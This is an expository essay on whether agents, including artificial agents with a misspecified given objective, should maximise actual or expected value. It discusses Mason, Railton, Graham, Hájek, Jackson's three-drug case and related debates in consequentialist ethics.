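# Should agents maximise expected or actual value under a misspecified objective?

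## What do actual value, expected value and a misspecified objective mean?

Consequentialist moral theories hold that the rightness of an act depends on how good its consequences are. The best known is utilitarianism, which measures consequences by happiness or welfare. Consequentialists disagree about whether rightness depends on an act's actual consequences or on those the agent had reason to expect. The same question arises for artificial agents built to maximise a stated objective, but the objective may also poorly represent what the designers wanted.

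In *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, Mason (2013) describes a driver approaching a familiar junction in the middle of the night. Other cars are rare, and she would probably see one if it came, but at her speed a crash would probably kill someone. If she gets home quickly, she can send an email before the London stock exchange opens and perhaps save a lot of people a lot of money. Suppose she speeds through without stopping and nothing happens because no other car was near, which she could not have known. The disagreement is about whether what she did was permissible.

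### Value in fact and value in expectation

The actual value of an act is the value of the outcome it has, or would have had if the agent had done it. Objective consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative has greater actual value. On this view the driver acted rightly, assuming the email had its intended effect. If a car had been coming, the same decision on the same evidence would have been wrong.

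A well-meant act can also turn out badly by chance. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the teenager dies when the bus has a freak accident. Objective consequentialists have to count the purchase as wrong. Some accept this but say Alice deserves no blame, since her motives were good and she could not have foreseen the accident.

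The words "would have had" in the definition of actual value matter because an objective consequentialist who ranks speeding above stopping needs the value of both outcomes, and only one of them ever occurs. PhilPapers' *Objective and Subjective Consequentialism*, a summary edited by the philosopher Douglas Portmore, notes that if determinism is true, each act has exactly one possible outcome. If determinism is false, there may be no fact about what the untaken act would have led to, only a spread of chances. An objective consequentialist can then use the objective chances, which are still facts about the world, whatever the agent has reason to think.

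The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Write U(o) for the value of an outcome o, and P(o | a) for the probability of o if the agent does act a. Then:

Expected value of a = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where the sum runs over every possible outcome. Subjective consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative has a higher expected value.

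PhilPapers gives an example on which the two views disagree. Someone shakes a die in a cup and turns the cup over on a table. A player may pay $6 to have the cup lifted, and she receives $12 if the die shows a six and nothing otherwise. The die does show a six, but she cannot see it. On her evidence the chance of a six is one in six, so playing has an expected value of 1/6 × $12 − $6 = −$4, against $0 for declining. The actual value of playing is $12 − $6 = $6. Objective consequentialists therefore say she should play, while subjective consequentialists say she should decline.

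The junction case is harder to settle because Mason gives no numbers. A crash is unlikely but would kill people, while the likely gain is money. If the probability of a crash times its badness exceeds the email's expected value, the driver acted wrongly, even though the road was empty. If it is lower, she acted rightly, and would have done so even if a car had come.

That calculation needs probabilities, and the agent's own may be bad. For example, a driver who has been lucky for ten years may be certain that she cannot crash. By her own probabilities, speeding then has the highest expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* separates a belief-relative "ought", which uses the agent's degrees of belief, from an evidence-relative one, which the philosopher Michael Zimmerman named "prospective". Prospectivism is the form of the expected-value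 view that uses the probabilities the agent's evidence supports, whatever the agent believes, so the driver's certainty does not affect whether she ought to speed.

Mason defends a softened version, which asks what a reasonable agent would believe in the circumstances, because she thinks perfect rationality is too high a standard for real people. She also allows that the prospectively best act may not have the highest expected value, for instance when the risks fall mostly on one person.

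If the driver could see every approach road and knew for certain what each act would lead to, the two views would agree. The expected value of each act would be a sum with one term, its actual value multiplied by a probability of 1. The views differ in non-ideal conditions, where the agent lacks facts, computing power, self-control or knowledge of what is valuable. The driver and the die player lack facts. A chess player has all the facts but lacks the computing power to find the best move.

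Writers in this debate use its key terms in different ways. Mason uses "subjectivism" for views that tie rightness to what the agent actually believes to be morally appropriate. Bergström (1996), in *Reflections on Consequentialism*, quotes the philosopher Peter Railton, who uses "subjective consequentialism" for a way of making decisions in which the agent tries, at each choice, to work out which act would do the most good. Philosophers have disagreed for a century even about how to use "right". Broad (1914) observed that G. E. Moore called the act with the best actual results "right", while Bertrand Russell called it only "most fortunate". Mason agrees with Russell in substance, and suggests the word "bestness" for what objectivists call rightness.

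The dispute can therefore seem to be only about the meaning of "ought", and some philosophers do accept several legitimate senses of the word. But the die player still has to pay or decline. If she ought to pay in one sense and ought to decline in another, distinguishing the senses doesn't settle which she should do.

### Criterion and decision procedure

Separating two jobs that a moral theory might do resolves some of the disagreement. A criterion of rightness states what makes an act right, whether or not anyone can use it to choose. A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose. According to act-utilitarianism, an individual act is right if and only if it has at least as much utility as any alternative. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, used the distinction between criterion and procedure against critics who thought this theory unworkable.

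*Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (Bales, 1973) sets out at length the critics' arguments about what happens when people try to apply the theory. One is that someone who stops to compare the benefits of rescuing a drowning man with those of leaving him has already left him. Another is that the comparisons never end. An agent choosing between A and B has to compare their consequences. But comparing them is itself an act, C, which she could perform or omit, so she ought first to compare A, B and C. That comparison is a fourth act, D, which she would also have to include, and so on.

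Bales replies that these arguments, even if sound, count only against choosing acts by estimating and comparing their probable consequences. They leave open whether utility is what makes acts right. He draws a comparison with physics, in which a man in a burning building stops to calculate his mass, to find out whether jumping from the window would kill him, and dies in the flames. Nobody concludes from this that Newton's laws are useless. A true criterion of rightness would be useful too, since people could judge rules of thumb by how many right acts they lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of investing, where the criterion of a good investment is its total return, but the best way to invest may be to buy an index fund and stop thinking about it.

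Bales confined his defence to theories of objective rightness, on which actual consequences count. Objective consequentialists can therefore adopt it unchanged. They keep actual value as the criterion and accept expected value as the procedure, since nobody can base a choice on outcomes that have not happened yet. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart held a similar view. By Mason's account, he thought the right act is the one that would actually have the best consequences, but that one ought to do what maximises probable benefit. On this view, the die player who declines acts wrongly but follows a sound procedure. Mason objects that Smart never defended distinguishing "right" from "ought".

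Subjective consequentialists can make a smaller concession in return. Their criterion is expected value, but they can recommend "do what will turn out best" as a procedure when the evidence leaves hardly any doubt about how things will turn out, because the two rules then pick the same acts and the simpler one is quicker. A passer-by who sees a child face down in a shallow pond doesn't need to calculate expected value. Subjective consequentialists also have reason not to use their own criterion as a procedure on every occasion. Working out the odds takes time, and tired drivers do it badly, so a fixed habit of stopping at junctions may well have a higher expected value than a fresh calculation at each one. Anyone who defends expected value only as a decision procedure can accept actual value as the criterion without changing their view.

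The criterion remains in dispute, and Bergström doubts that Bales's distinction protects the objective view. He imagines that he is about to go to the cinema. With the same money he could buy a lottery ticket, win a million dollars and give it to Oxfam. Ten thousand tickets are unsold, the winner is number 4711, and he could ask for it by number. By the objective criterion, that is what he ought to do, and going to the cinema is wrong. Bergström takes this to refute the criterion, because he holds that moral norms exist to guide action and this one cannot. An objective consequentialist who follows Bales will accept that he ought to buy ticket 4711 but deny that a criterion has to guide action. The example does show that a criterion of actual value can require an act that no deliberation could have identified.

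### True value and given objective

Expected value is calculated from probabilities and values, and the problems discussed so far concern only the probabilities. Mason points out that theorists face the same choice about values. They can use the values the agent actually holds, the values it would be reasonable to hold, or the correct values, if there are any. For machines this choice becomes practical, because people have to specify the values.

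Mason's paper describes a company that uses computer programs to make investments and whose directors care only about profit. Since nobody knows which investments will do well, the designers will build the programs to pick the prospectively best option. Mason argues that it would be irrational to build a program that acted only when it was certain of the maximum gain. To keep the argument about uncertainty alone, Mason stipulates that better outcomes are exactly those in which the company makes more money, leaving out shame, glory and the like. Real directors usually care about other things too, so without the stipulation, what they value is one function and profit is another.

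True value, or U, is the value that the agent's acts should serve. For an artificial agent, this is usually what its designers or users want. The given objective, or V, is the function that people built, trained or told the agent to maximise. Whether a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on is a separate question. In Mason's example, U and V are the same function. The given objective is misspecified if it ranks some outcomes differently from true value.

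A programmer could produce a misspecified objective by forgetting to convert currencies. If the investment program counts a yen as a dollar, then V ranks a gain of 10,000 yen above a gain of 500 dollars, though the directors would much prefer the 500 dollars. This objective includes every gain and loss but counts some at the wrong rate.

An incomplete objective is a misspecified objective that leaves out something that matters. Suppose the programmer gets the currencies right, but the directors would be ashamed to profit from a firm that poisons a river. If V counts only money, it ranks a profitable stake in the polluting firm above a slightly less profitable stake in a clean firm, even though the directors prefer the clean one.

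Both definitions depend on how V ranks outcomes, but an objective used under uncertainty also has to get the distances between outcomes right. Suppose U assigns three outcomes the values 0, 8 and 10, and V assigns them 0, 2 and 10. The order is the same, so V is not misspecified, and an agent that knew what each act would lead to would make the same choices with either function. Suppose the agent must instead choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the worst and the best. The gamble has an expected value of 5 on both scales, while the middle outcome is worth 8 on U and 2 on V. An agent maximising expected U would therefore take the middle outcome, and one maximising expected V would gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about ethics, that an outcome that is twice as good need not have twice the utility, so long as better outcomes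 have higher utility.

Two gaps are now in play. One lies between what the agent expects and what happens, and the other between the objective it was given and what is valuable. They are independent of each other. A program with a perfect statement of the directors' wishes can still lose their money through bad luck. A program that foresaw every share price, but whose objective omitted the river, would still buy the poisoner's shares, because better forecasts narrow the first gap and leave the second as wide as before. Crossing the two gaps yields four standards by which to assess an act:

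| | Outcome in fact | Expectation on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **True value** | actual U | expected U |
| **Given objective** | actual V | expected V |

The debate between objective and subjective consequentialists concerns only the top row, because both sides measure outcomes by what is really valuable and disagree about whether to use the actual or the expected value. An artificial agent that simply calculates with the objective it has been given uses expected V.

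## Why hold that the right act is the one that turns out best?

Objective consequentialism can demand a great deal. In Bergström's lottery ticket example, it implies that spending an evening at the cinema is wrong because of a winning number that nobody could have guessed. Philosophers who accept such conclusions usually start from why consequences matter.

### From what matters to what is right

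In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) traces consequentialism to the idea that certain things matter to people above all else. His candidates include happiness, knowledge, autonomy and beauty. He concludes that whether people actually realise these ends should matter most in morality. The right act is therefore the one available to the agent that would in fact most promote the good.

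On this view, what matters about the driver's speeding is whether anyone dies and whether the email saves people money. The probability of a crash is not a further harm, and if she gets home safely, nobody is worse off because a car might have come. If the rightness of an act depends only on what matters, it should depend on what actually happened.

A subjective consequentialist can accept nearly all of this but disputes the final inference. Expected value is calculated from the values of outcomes, and using it doesn't require thinking that probabilities are good or bad in themselves. But the values of outcomes may determine which outcomes would be good without determining what someone should choose before she knows what will happen.

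G. E. Moore, writing in 1912, relied on the case of an agent who knows all the consequences of an act. He took it to be self-evident that knowingly making the world worse than one could have is always wrong. An objectivist can add that the act is wrong because its outcome is worse, and that the knowledge only lets the agent see this. The act would then be just as wrong without the knowledge. But when an agent knows all the consequences, actual and expected value are the same, so we can't tell from this case which of the two made the act wrong.

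Much of Railton's argument defends the objective criterion against the charge that living by it would ruin people's lives. In his example, Juan normally sees his wife Linda every other week, but one week he makes an extra trip because she seems depressed. If Juan knows that sending the fare to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village would do more good, even after counting Linda's unhappiness, Railton says he acts wrongly by making the trip. But a man who would have sent the money might have to be less devoted to Linda, and might become cynical and do less good over his life. So Juan may have reason to keep a character that sometimes leads him to act wrongly, even deliberately.

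Railton extends the point by imagining an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity unless people follow Kantian morality. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and even to erase their own theory from human memory. Railton denies that this would make consequentialism false, because the conditions under which a theory is true differ from those under which people should accept it.

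These cases support separating the criterion from the decision procedure, as Bales did, but they give little reason to prefer actual to expected value. Juan knows what each act will lead to, so his trip is wrong by both criteria. Railton says in a note that he could have made his main arguments with expected value.

### Wrong acts without blame

Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness* describes a case where the two criteria conflict. Gomez is looking for her wallet in the dark, and Chen can help by turning on the light. All of Chen's evidence indicates that the switch will do nothing else, but it will also set off a bomb that kills twenty innocent people. Many philosophers find it obvious that Chen does nothing wrong by flipping the switch, and reject objectivism for that reason.

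Graham gives a qualified defence of objectivism that also covers non-consequentialist theories. He replies that Chen acts wrongly but is not to blame, and he thinks such cases are common. For example, someone who takes another person's identical jacket from a cloakroom has interfered with that person's property, but indignation would be out of place if he had no way of knowing the jacket wasn't his.

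Moore made the best-known use of this reply. He imagined a man who takes every possible care but whose plan fails because of an accident he could not have foreseen. Moore thought it natural to say that the man is not to blame, which is different from saying that he acted rightly. Blaming someone is itself an act with consequences, and blaming careful people does no good. A consequentialist can therefore excuse the man and still call his act wrong. Broad noticed how much Moore's theory uses the idea of justifiable praise and blame.

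The objection is harder to answer before the act than after it. If all the evidence favours one course while the man is still deciding, it seems clear that he ought to take it. Moore answered that we would be justified in telling him so, although this might turn out to be false. He accepted the paradox that if the man ignored the evidence and chose another course, he could deserve the strongest condemnation for an act that was in fact right. Graham accepts the same result for Chen, who would be blameworthy for leaving the switch alone even though flipping it is wrong.

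Moore's reply explains why people resist calling Chen's act wrong, since they may only be reluctant to blame her. But the objectivist must then also say when people deserve blame. A simple account is that they deserve it for doing what they believe is wrong. Smith tests this account in *Subjective Rightness* with three security guards, each in a skyscraper that a plane has hit.

Tom, a guard, believes that the lifts will fail and sends the office workers down the stairs. The building collapses on them, though the lifts would have got them out. Joan, another guard, also believes that the lifts will fail, and she sends her ex-husband's colleagues down in them out of spite. They survive. The simple account, that the right act is the one that turns out best, can explain both cases. Tom did wrong and Joan did right, though each believed the opposite.

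Pete, the third guard, thinks the workers have a 20 per cent chance of surviving if they take the lifts, which may fail before they reach the ground, and a 50 per cent chance if they take the stairs, which may be too slow. He chooses the stairs, and the workers die. Pete is no more to blame than Tom, but he did not believe that his act was objectively right, because he did not know which route would save anyone. Smith concludes that moral theory needs a notion of subjective rightness to explain why the stairs were the appropriate choice.

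An objectivist could answer that Pete is blameless because he took the route most likely to be the right one. That answer ranks the routes by their probabilities, which adds a standard for choosing to the criterion of rightness. Many objectivists accept both. Graham lists Fred Feldman among the objectivists and notes that Feldman later favoured a "two-level" theory, with one principle for what makes acts right and another for guiding choice. The guiding principle would still need care, because the act most likely to be right need not have the highest expected value, as in the well-known case of a doctor choosing between a safe drug and two risky ones.

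Other critics conclude from cases like Pete's that objectivism is false because nobody can use it under uncertainty. Graham doubts that they have explained what "use" means. A small child with no concept of right and wrong can't use any moral theory, but that doesn't refute any of them. He also imagines Lopez, who knows that pressing a button has a 50 per cent chance of producing more utility than doing nothing and a 50 per cent chance of making no difference. She can use objective utilitarianism to decide to press it.

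For harder choices, Graham draws an analogy with a self-interested person who comes to believe that only pleasure and pain affect how well off she is. Her theory of well-being doesn't refer to her evidence, but she can still use it to value the possible outcomes and then use decision theory to choose among her options. Graham sees no reason why a conscientious person couldn't do the same with an objective moral theory. Critics may object that this person is relying on decision theory as well as the moral theory, but Graham points out that subjective theories also need supplementing, in their case with ordinary deductive logic.

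The reply rebuts the claim that objectivism leaves people helpless. But Graham's agent takes a ranking of outcomes from her moral theory, and a prospectivist could use the same ranking. When she chooses, she gets the probabilities from her evidence.

### Hindsight, inquiry and advice

Other arguments for objectivism start from how people use "ought". Suppose Chen survives the explosion. She will probably say, "I ought to have left that switch alone." She is speaking about the moment of choice, and nobody would correct her by pointing out that she had no evidence of a bomb. If what she says is true, she ought to have left the switch alone, whatever her evidence was at the time.

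Opponents can take Chen's remark as an expression of regret, or as a judgement relative to what she knows now. They can also point to remarks that favour their own view. If a driver speeds through the empty junction, a passenger may say, "You shouldn't have done that," and this doesn't seem false just because the road was empty. An objectivist has to say that the passenger is really blaming the driver, which is as much a reinterpretation as saying that Chen is expressing regret.

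If "ought" has several senses, Chen may be using one sense before the explosion and another after it, so hindsight proves nothing. Graham rejects this reply. He argues that a morally conscientious person who wonders what it would be wrong to do is asking one question, and that the dispute is about what determines the answer.

That gives the objectivist an argument from inquiry. Suppose the die player, who may pay $6 for a chance of $12, can first pay to peek under the cup. She would naturally say that she wants to find out whether she ought to play. If what she ought to do depended on her present evidence, she would have nothing to find out, since on that evidence she ought to decline. Looking would replace that answer with a new one. The objectivist can take what she says literally, because on the objective view how the die landed already determines whether she ought to play, and a peek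 would reveal it.

However, expected value explains why she should look. Without a peek, her best option is to decline, which is worth $0. If she peeks, she has a one-in-six chance of seeing a six and gaining $6, and otherwise she declines. The peek is therefore worth 1/6 × $6 = $1 before its cost, so she should buy it for 50 cents. Her uncertainty about the die is enough to give her a reason to look, even if there is no hidden fact about what she ought to do.

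The objective criterion also has a difficulty here, because it makes buying the peek wrong even though a conscientious inquirer would buy it. The die does show a six, so she does best to pay the $6 at once and gain $6. Peeking first would reduce her gain to $5.50. Objectivists can recommend peeking as part of a sound decision procedure, but they can't say that she acts rightly in following it.

Objectivists also argue from advice. Suppose a friend has seen the die, and the player asks him, "Ought I to play?" He says yes. He seems to have answered the question she asked, and it would be perverse of him to say no because her evidence favours declining. The objectivist infers that her question was about the facts.

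One reply is that the friend changes her evidence by speaking. Once she trusts him, playing has the highest expected value for her, so his advice is true when she acts on it. This reply doesn't cover a friend who watches through a window and thinks "She ought to play" but can't tell her. Opponents have to say that he means only that playing would turn out best, or that he is judging by his own evidence.

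Advice given on incomplete evidence suggests that they may be right about the second of these. Suppose the friend knows only that the die shows an even number. The chance of a six is then one in three, so playing has an expected value of 1/3 × $12 − $6 = −$2, and he should tell her to decline. On the objective view his answer is false, since the die shows a six. Moore could say, as he did about the man still deciding, that the friend is justified in saying something false. But if good advisers with incomplete evidence are talking about what their evidence supports, the example of a friend who has seen the die gives little reason to think that advisers with complete evidence are talking about something else.

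### Is there a fact about what would have happened?

All these arguments require a fact about which available act would have turned out best. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that there are enough such facts. He quotes Julia Driver's definition of consequentialism, on which an act's moral quality depends on its consequences "relative to the consequences of alternative actions open to the agent". Suppose someone helps an old woman across the street instead of going to the pub. Helping has consequences, but going to the pub has none because it didn't happen. Taken literally, the comparison makes helping both the best act and the worst act, because it is the only one with any consequences.

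Objective consequentialists will say they mean the consequences the other act would have had. Hájek thinks this commits them to facts that don't exist. If the world is indeterministic, the first coin tossed after the imaginary trip to the pub might have landed heads and might have landed tails, so it is not true that it would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails. The same goes for every later lottery, for which children people would have conceived, since that depends on tiny differences in timing, and for everything those children and their descendants would have done. The other act's consequences therefore have no definite total value.

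Hájek argues that determinism would not help. Even if the exact state of the world and the laws of nature fix everything that follows, "going to the pub" is too imprecise a description to fix an outcome. Arriving 17 milliseconds after a given second might lead to different descendants from arriving 18 milliseconds after it. A more precise description would narrow the outcomes, but nobody can choose to arrive at one millisecond rather than the next. Hájek calls this problem clumsiness. It would remain even if God told the agent which millisecond was best, so it differs from cluelessness, which is ignorance of the distant effects of one's acts.

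Defenders of the objective view can try to hold the rest of the world fixed when they ask what another act would have led to. If someone declines a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, people say that she would have won if she had bet. Hájek replies that even a small act disturbs the surrounding electromagnetic field, so much less of the world is independent of the act than people suppose. Other philosophers accept basic facts about what would have happened in every unrealised case. Hájek objects that this requires infinitely many facts that nothing else about the world determines.

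A more modest defence counts only rough and near consequences. The old woman would have been happier for a few minutes, and the visitor to the pub would have enjoyed an hour or two. Hájek admits that denying such claims goes against common sense. The defence also works for the examples on which the two sides most clearly disagree, since lifting the cup does not change the number on the die. But it gives up the idea that all of an act's consequences count, and it fails where near consequences depend on chance. Hájek imagines a psychopath who could connect a doomsday device to a fair coin, so that billions die if it lands heads. If he doesn't connect it, there is no fact about whether billions would have died. A theory based only on what would have happened therefore can't explain what is wrong with connecting it.

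Hájek points out that Vessel, a philosopher sympathetic to objective consequentialism, had already seen the difficulty in a case where a demon offers a utilitarian a coin flip. A sympathiser can escape by giving up the claim that each act has one outcome. Hájek proposes that the objective view should rank acts by their objective chances:

Objective expected value of a = Σ Ch(o | a) × U(o)

Here Ch(o | a) is the chance, at the time of choice, of outcome o given act a. This chance exists whether or not anyone performs the act. It also varies much less than the outcome does with small differences in how the act is performed. A fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads whoever tosses it and however high, within reason. Similarly, arriving at the pub slightly earlier or later hardly affects the chances of what follows.

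On this version, even an objective consequentialist maximises an expectation, though she may still disagree with a prospectivist. The die under the cup has already landed, so the chance that it shows a six is 1, and the player should still pay. But the verdict on Alice's buying the bus ticket changes. If the accident was a genuine matter of chance and was very unlikely when she bought the ticket, she acted rightly, and nobody has to defend her by saying that she acted wrongly but wasn't to blame.

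The revision has its own problem, because one event may have more than one objective chance. Suppose a machine is about to throw a die, and the player may bet on the same terms as before. If the laws of mechanics are deterministic and the machine's exact state will lead to a six, the chance of a six under those laws is 1. Under the statistical laws that govern fair dice, it is one in six. Neither figure depends on what anyone believes. The expected value of betting is $6 using the first chance and −$4 using the second, so the objective view implies both that the player should bet and that the player should decline, unless it includes a rule for choosing between the chances.

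Using the mechanical chances would return us to actual value, and rightness would again depend on differences of milliseconds. The statistical chances are steady, as Hájek's proposal requires, but a consequentialist has to explain why they are the ones that count morally. She might say that we blame people for pulling triggers and not for arranging molecules, so moral assessment belongs at the coarser level. But that would make rightness depend on facts about blame, and Moore's defence of the objective view relied on separating rightness from blame.

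### Can anyone do what turns out best?

Even if there is always a fact about which act is best, agents may be unable to do what objective consequentialism requires. According to the principle that "ought" implies "can", people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, Howard-Snyder (1997) argues that the theory violates this principle because we cannot produce the best consequences available to us.

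That sounds contradictory, since the best consequences come from an act the agent can perform. Howard-Snyder explains it with a game of chess against Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion. She can make any of many series of moves, at least one of which would beat him, but she can't beat him. Similarly, an agent may be able to perform the best act and yet be unable to bring about the best outcome.

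The main defence is to restrict the theory to acts that agents can perform. Railton, for example, counts an act as available if the agent would succeed if he tried to perform it. Bergström would have succeeded if he had tried to buy ticket 4711, but he would almost certainly have failed if he had tried to win the lottery. An objective consequentialist can say that he was able to buy that ticket and had a duty to do so, even though buying it would also have been a way of winning.

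Qizilbash (1999), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, thinks that Howard-Snyder does not take this defence seriously enough. Howard-Snyder (1999), in *Response to Carlson and Qizilbash*, tries to rebut both him and Erik Carlson, whose objections she says rely mainly on different senses of "can" and "ought". Andrić (2016) attributes the agent's alleged inability to do what will be best to her not knowing what that is. In a later chapter, Andrić argues that objective consequentialism is compatible with the principle, though he also criticises Carlson's objections.

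Andrić also considers how far Howard-Snyder's argument depends on theories of ability, and on whether knowing how to do something consists in knowing facts. If being able to beat Karpov requires knowing which moves would win, then ignorance can make a player unable to beat him. If it requires only that some series of moves within her power would win, then she is already able to beat him, though that sounds strange.

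Qizilbash argues that other arguments from "ought implies can" discredit even this restricted form of objective consequentialism, and that they also cause problems for a similarly restricted form of subjective consequentialism. An agent may be able to perform the act with the highest expected value but unable to identify it, just as Howard-Snyder is unable to identify the moves that would beat Karpov.

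## Does ignorance of the facts require maximising expected value?

In the best-known example against objectivism, the agent knows the possible outcomes and their odds, so she can easily identify the act with the highest expected value. Nearly everyone agrees about what she should do, even though she knows that it is not the best thing she could do.

### A doctor and three drugs

In Frank Jackson's 1991 example, Jill is a doctor whose patient, John, has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She can prescribe one of three drugs. Drug A is very likely to relieve the complaint but will not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and Jill has no way of telling which is which.

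The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds numbers to the case, valuing a partial cure at 90, a complete cure at 100 and John's death at −100. B and C are equally likely to be the complete cure.

| | B is the cure (1/2) | C is the cure (1/2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prescribe A** | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| **Prescribe B** | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| **Prescribe C** | −100 | 100 | 0 |

Drug A has the highest expected value by a wide margin, and the verdict does not depend on these exact figures. They favour the risky drugs, because they count death as only as bad as curing a skin complaint is good. Even so, if p is Jill's probability that B is the cure, B's expected value is 100p − 100(1 − p), which is greater than A's 90 only when p is greater than 0.95. If death were worth −10,000, she would need to be about 99.9 per cent sure. The table also treats the partial cure as certain, but if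 A had a one-in-ten chance of doing nothing, counted as 0, its expected value would be 81 and she should still prescribe it.

Mason traces this kind of example to Donald Regan, who gave a version in 1980. In Regan's case, Whiff and Poof each choose whether to push a button. The result is worth 10 if both push or neither does, and 0 if only one pushes. Whiff can also override the buttons, which produces 9 whatever Poof does. If Whiff thinks Poof is equally likely to push or not, then pushing and not pushing each have an expected value of 5. Whiff should therefore override, although one of the other two options is certain to be better.

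These cases count against two simple rules for choosing. The first is to do what is best. If B is the cure, this rule requires Jill to prescribe B, but she has no way of knowing that B is the cure. The second is to do what is most likely to be best. Jill could follow this rule, but she would have to gamble with John's life, because B and C each have a one-in-two chance of being the best drug and A has no chance of being the best.

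The second rule worked for Pete, the security guard in Smith's example, because the stairs were the route most likely to save the office workers and also had the highest expected value. It fails for Jill because it ignores how far an option might fall short of the best outcome. Prescribing A falls short by 10, while prescribing B has an even chance of falling short by 200.

Jackson's case is also a problem for the weaker principle that if someone is certain what she objectively ought to do, she ought to do it. Jill is certain that she objectively ought not to prescribe A. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it doesn't follow that she ought not to prescribe it given her uncertainty. She knows that A is not the best option, but that is little help when she doesn't know which option is.

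Ignorance doesn't always produce this conflict. If Jill had only B and C to choose from, they would have equal expected value and be equally likely to be best, so neither rule would favour either. The conflict arises because she has a safe option that is nearly as good as the best one, while a mistake with either of the others would be very bad. The driver at the junction may be in a similar position. Speeding is the act most likely to be best, because the road is usually empty, but stopping is a small loss compared with a fatal crash.

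### The argument from non-ideal conditions

Subjective consequentialists use such cases to argue for a general criterion of rightness. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Agents often have to choose without knowing which option would turn out best, and Jill is in this position.
2. Jill ought to prescribe A, although she knows that it is not the best option.
3. If an agent ought to choose an option, that option is right.
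4. So the right option is sometimes not the best one. (From 2 and 3.)
5. Jill ought to prescribe A because it has the highest expected value on her evidence, and the same explanation applies to other choices that agents make in ignorance.
6. So, when agents lack the facts, the right option is the one with the highest expected value. (From 3 and 5.)

Step 4 is enough to refute objective consequentialism. Step 6 also depends on premise 5, which the example does little to support. A doctor who always chose the option with the least bad worst outcome would also prescribe A, without using probabilities. Jackson's case therefore makes it plausible that risk matters, but doesn't settle whether expected value is the right way to weigh it.

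If Jill had full information, subjective and objective consequentialists would agree. Suppose she discovers that a patient's blood type determines which drug is the cure, and that drug B is the cure for John. The expected values of A, B and C are now 90, 100 and −100, the same as their actual values, so both views imply that she should prescribe B.

Objectivists accept premise 1, since they know that people are often ignorant. To avoid step 4, they have to reject premise 2 or premise 3. Moore's and Fred Feldman's views of rightness require rejecting premise 2. Graham rejects premise 3, as Smart did when he distinguished the right act from the one we ought to do. Other philosophers think the argument uses "ought" and "right" in different senses.

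### Wrong but blameless

Feldman discussed a case like Jackson's in 1986 and, by Mason's account, concluded that the doctor ought to prescribe whichever drug would actually be best. If that is B, Jill ought to prescribe B. An objectivist can explain our reluctance to accept this with Moore's distinction between wrongness and blame. On this view, Jill acts wrongly if she prescribes A, but we shouldn't blame her for it, and we should blame her if she prescribes B, even if John recovers.

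This reply is less convincing here than in the case of Chen, who had no idea that her light switch was connected to a bomb. Jill knows that A is not the best drug, so if she is an objectivist she knows that prescribing it is wrong. Sepielli's *Subjective and Objective Reasons* credits Zimmerman with the objection that, according to objectivism, a morally conscientious person in such a case will knowingly do wrong. Zimmerman (2006) rejects the view that obligation concerns maximising actual value and defends a version of the expected-value view.

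The objectivist can answer that Jill is still ignorant of something important: she knows that A is wrong but not which of the other drugs is right, so she can't simply choose the right one. This position is consistent, but the objectivist must explain why she would deserve blame for prescribing B, which might be the right act, and none for prescribing A, which is certainly wrong. The obvious explanation is that B carries an unreasonable risk of killing John. To say which risks are unreasonable, the objectivist has to consider how likely the outcomes are and how bad they would be. Considerations like those in expected value then determine whether Jill deserves blame, even though they don't determine whether she acts rightly.

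### Doing and trying

As a compromise, Persson (2008) proposes in *A Consequentialist Distinction between What We Ought to Do and Ought to Try* that we ought to do what maximises actual value but ought to try to do what maximises expected value. On this view, if B is the cure, Jill ought to prescribe B but ought to try to prescribe A. Persson argues that consequentialists can consistently accept both claims.

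The proposal keeps Moore's criterion and explains why it seems so clear that Jill should choose A, since we may be thinking about what she should set out to do. The proposal works most naturally when an agent could try and fail. For example, a goalkeeper ought to save a penalty, but he can't tell where the ball will go, so he ought to try by diving to the likelier side.

Jill, however, will succeed in prescribing any drug she tries to prescribe. On Persson's view, she ought to try to prescribe A but ought not to prescribe it, and she can't follow both pieces of advice.

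It is also unclear why actual value should determine what Jill ought to do but not what she ought to try to do. She could try to prescribe B, and if B is the cure, trying would have the best results. A defender of the difference might answer that people decide what to try based on what they believe, so a standard for trying has to use the information they have. But then expected value is the standard for everything Jill can settle by deliberating, and a subjective consequentialist may feel that this is most of what they wanted.

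### Knowingly doing wrong

Graham accepts that Jill ought to prescribe A but denies that this makes it right. According to Mason, Graham argued in 2010 that we sometimes ought to do what we know is wrong, to avoid the risk of doing something worse. Prescribing A is only slightly wrong compared with prescribing the drug that kills John, which is gravely wrong. He later suggested that a conscientious person could combine an objective moral theory with decision theory, which also leads to prescribing A.

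Graham's view requires wrongness to come in degrees. He describes a morally conscientious person as someone particularly concerned to avoid wrongdoing. If Jill cared only about whether she did wrong, she would have a reason to gamble on B, because A is certain to be wrong and B has an even chance of being right. She has a reason to choose A only if she also cares how wrong her act might be.

Mason doubts that degrees of wrongness add anything to degrees of badness. She considers an agent who can tell a lie or take one of two other options. One of those two will cause a death and the other will have only good results, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A moderate deontologist, who thinks lying is wrong in itself but also cares about consequences, will say that the agent should lie. Graham could explain this by saying that lying is less wrong than causing a death, but we could equally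 say that it is less bad.

Mason imagines a ranking of wrongness that is not a ranking of badness by supposing that a deity has handed down a list of acts from most to least wrong. If the list includes quantities, an agent can weigh them against probabilities, but Mason thinks the quantities would work like amounts of badness. If the list gives only an order, the agent can't tell whether a small chance of doing something very wrong is worse than certainly doing something slightly wrong. Mason concludes that Graham's proposal either agrees with prospectivism in clumsier language or can't be put into practice.

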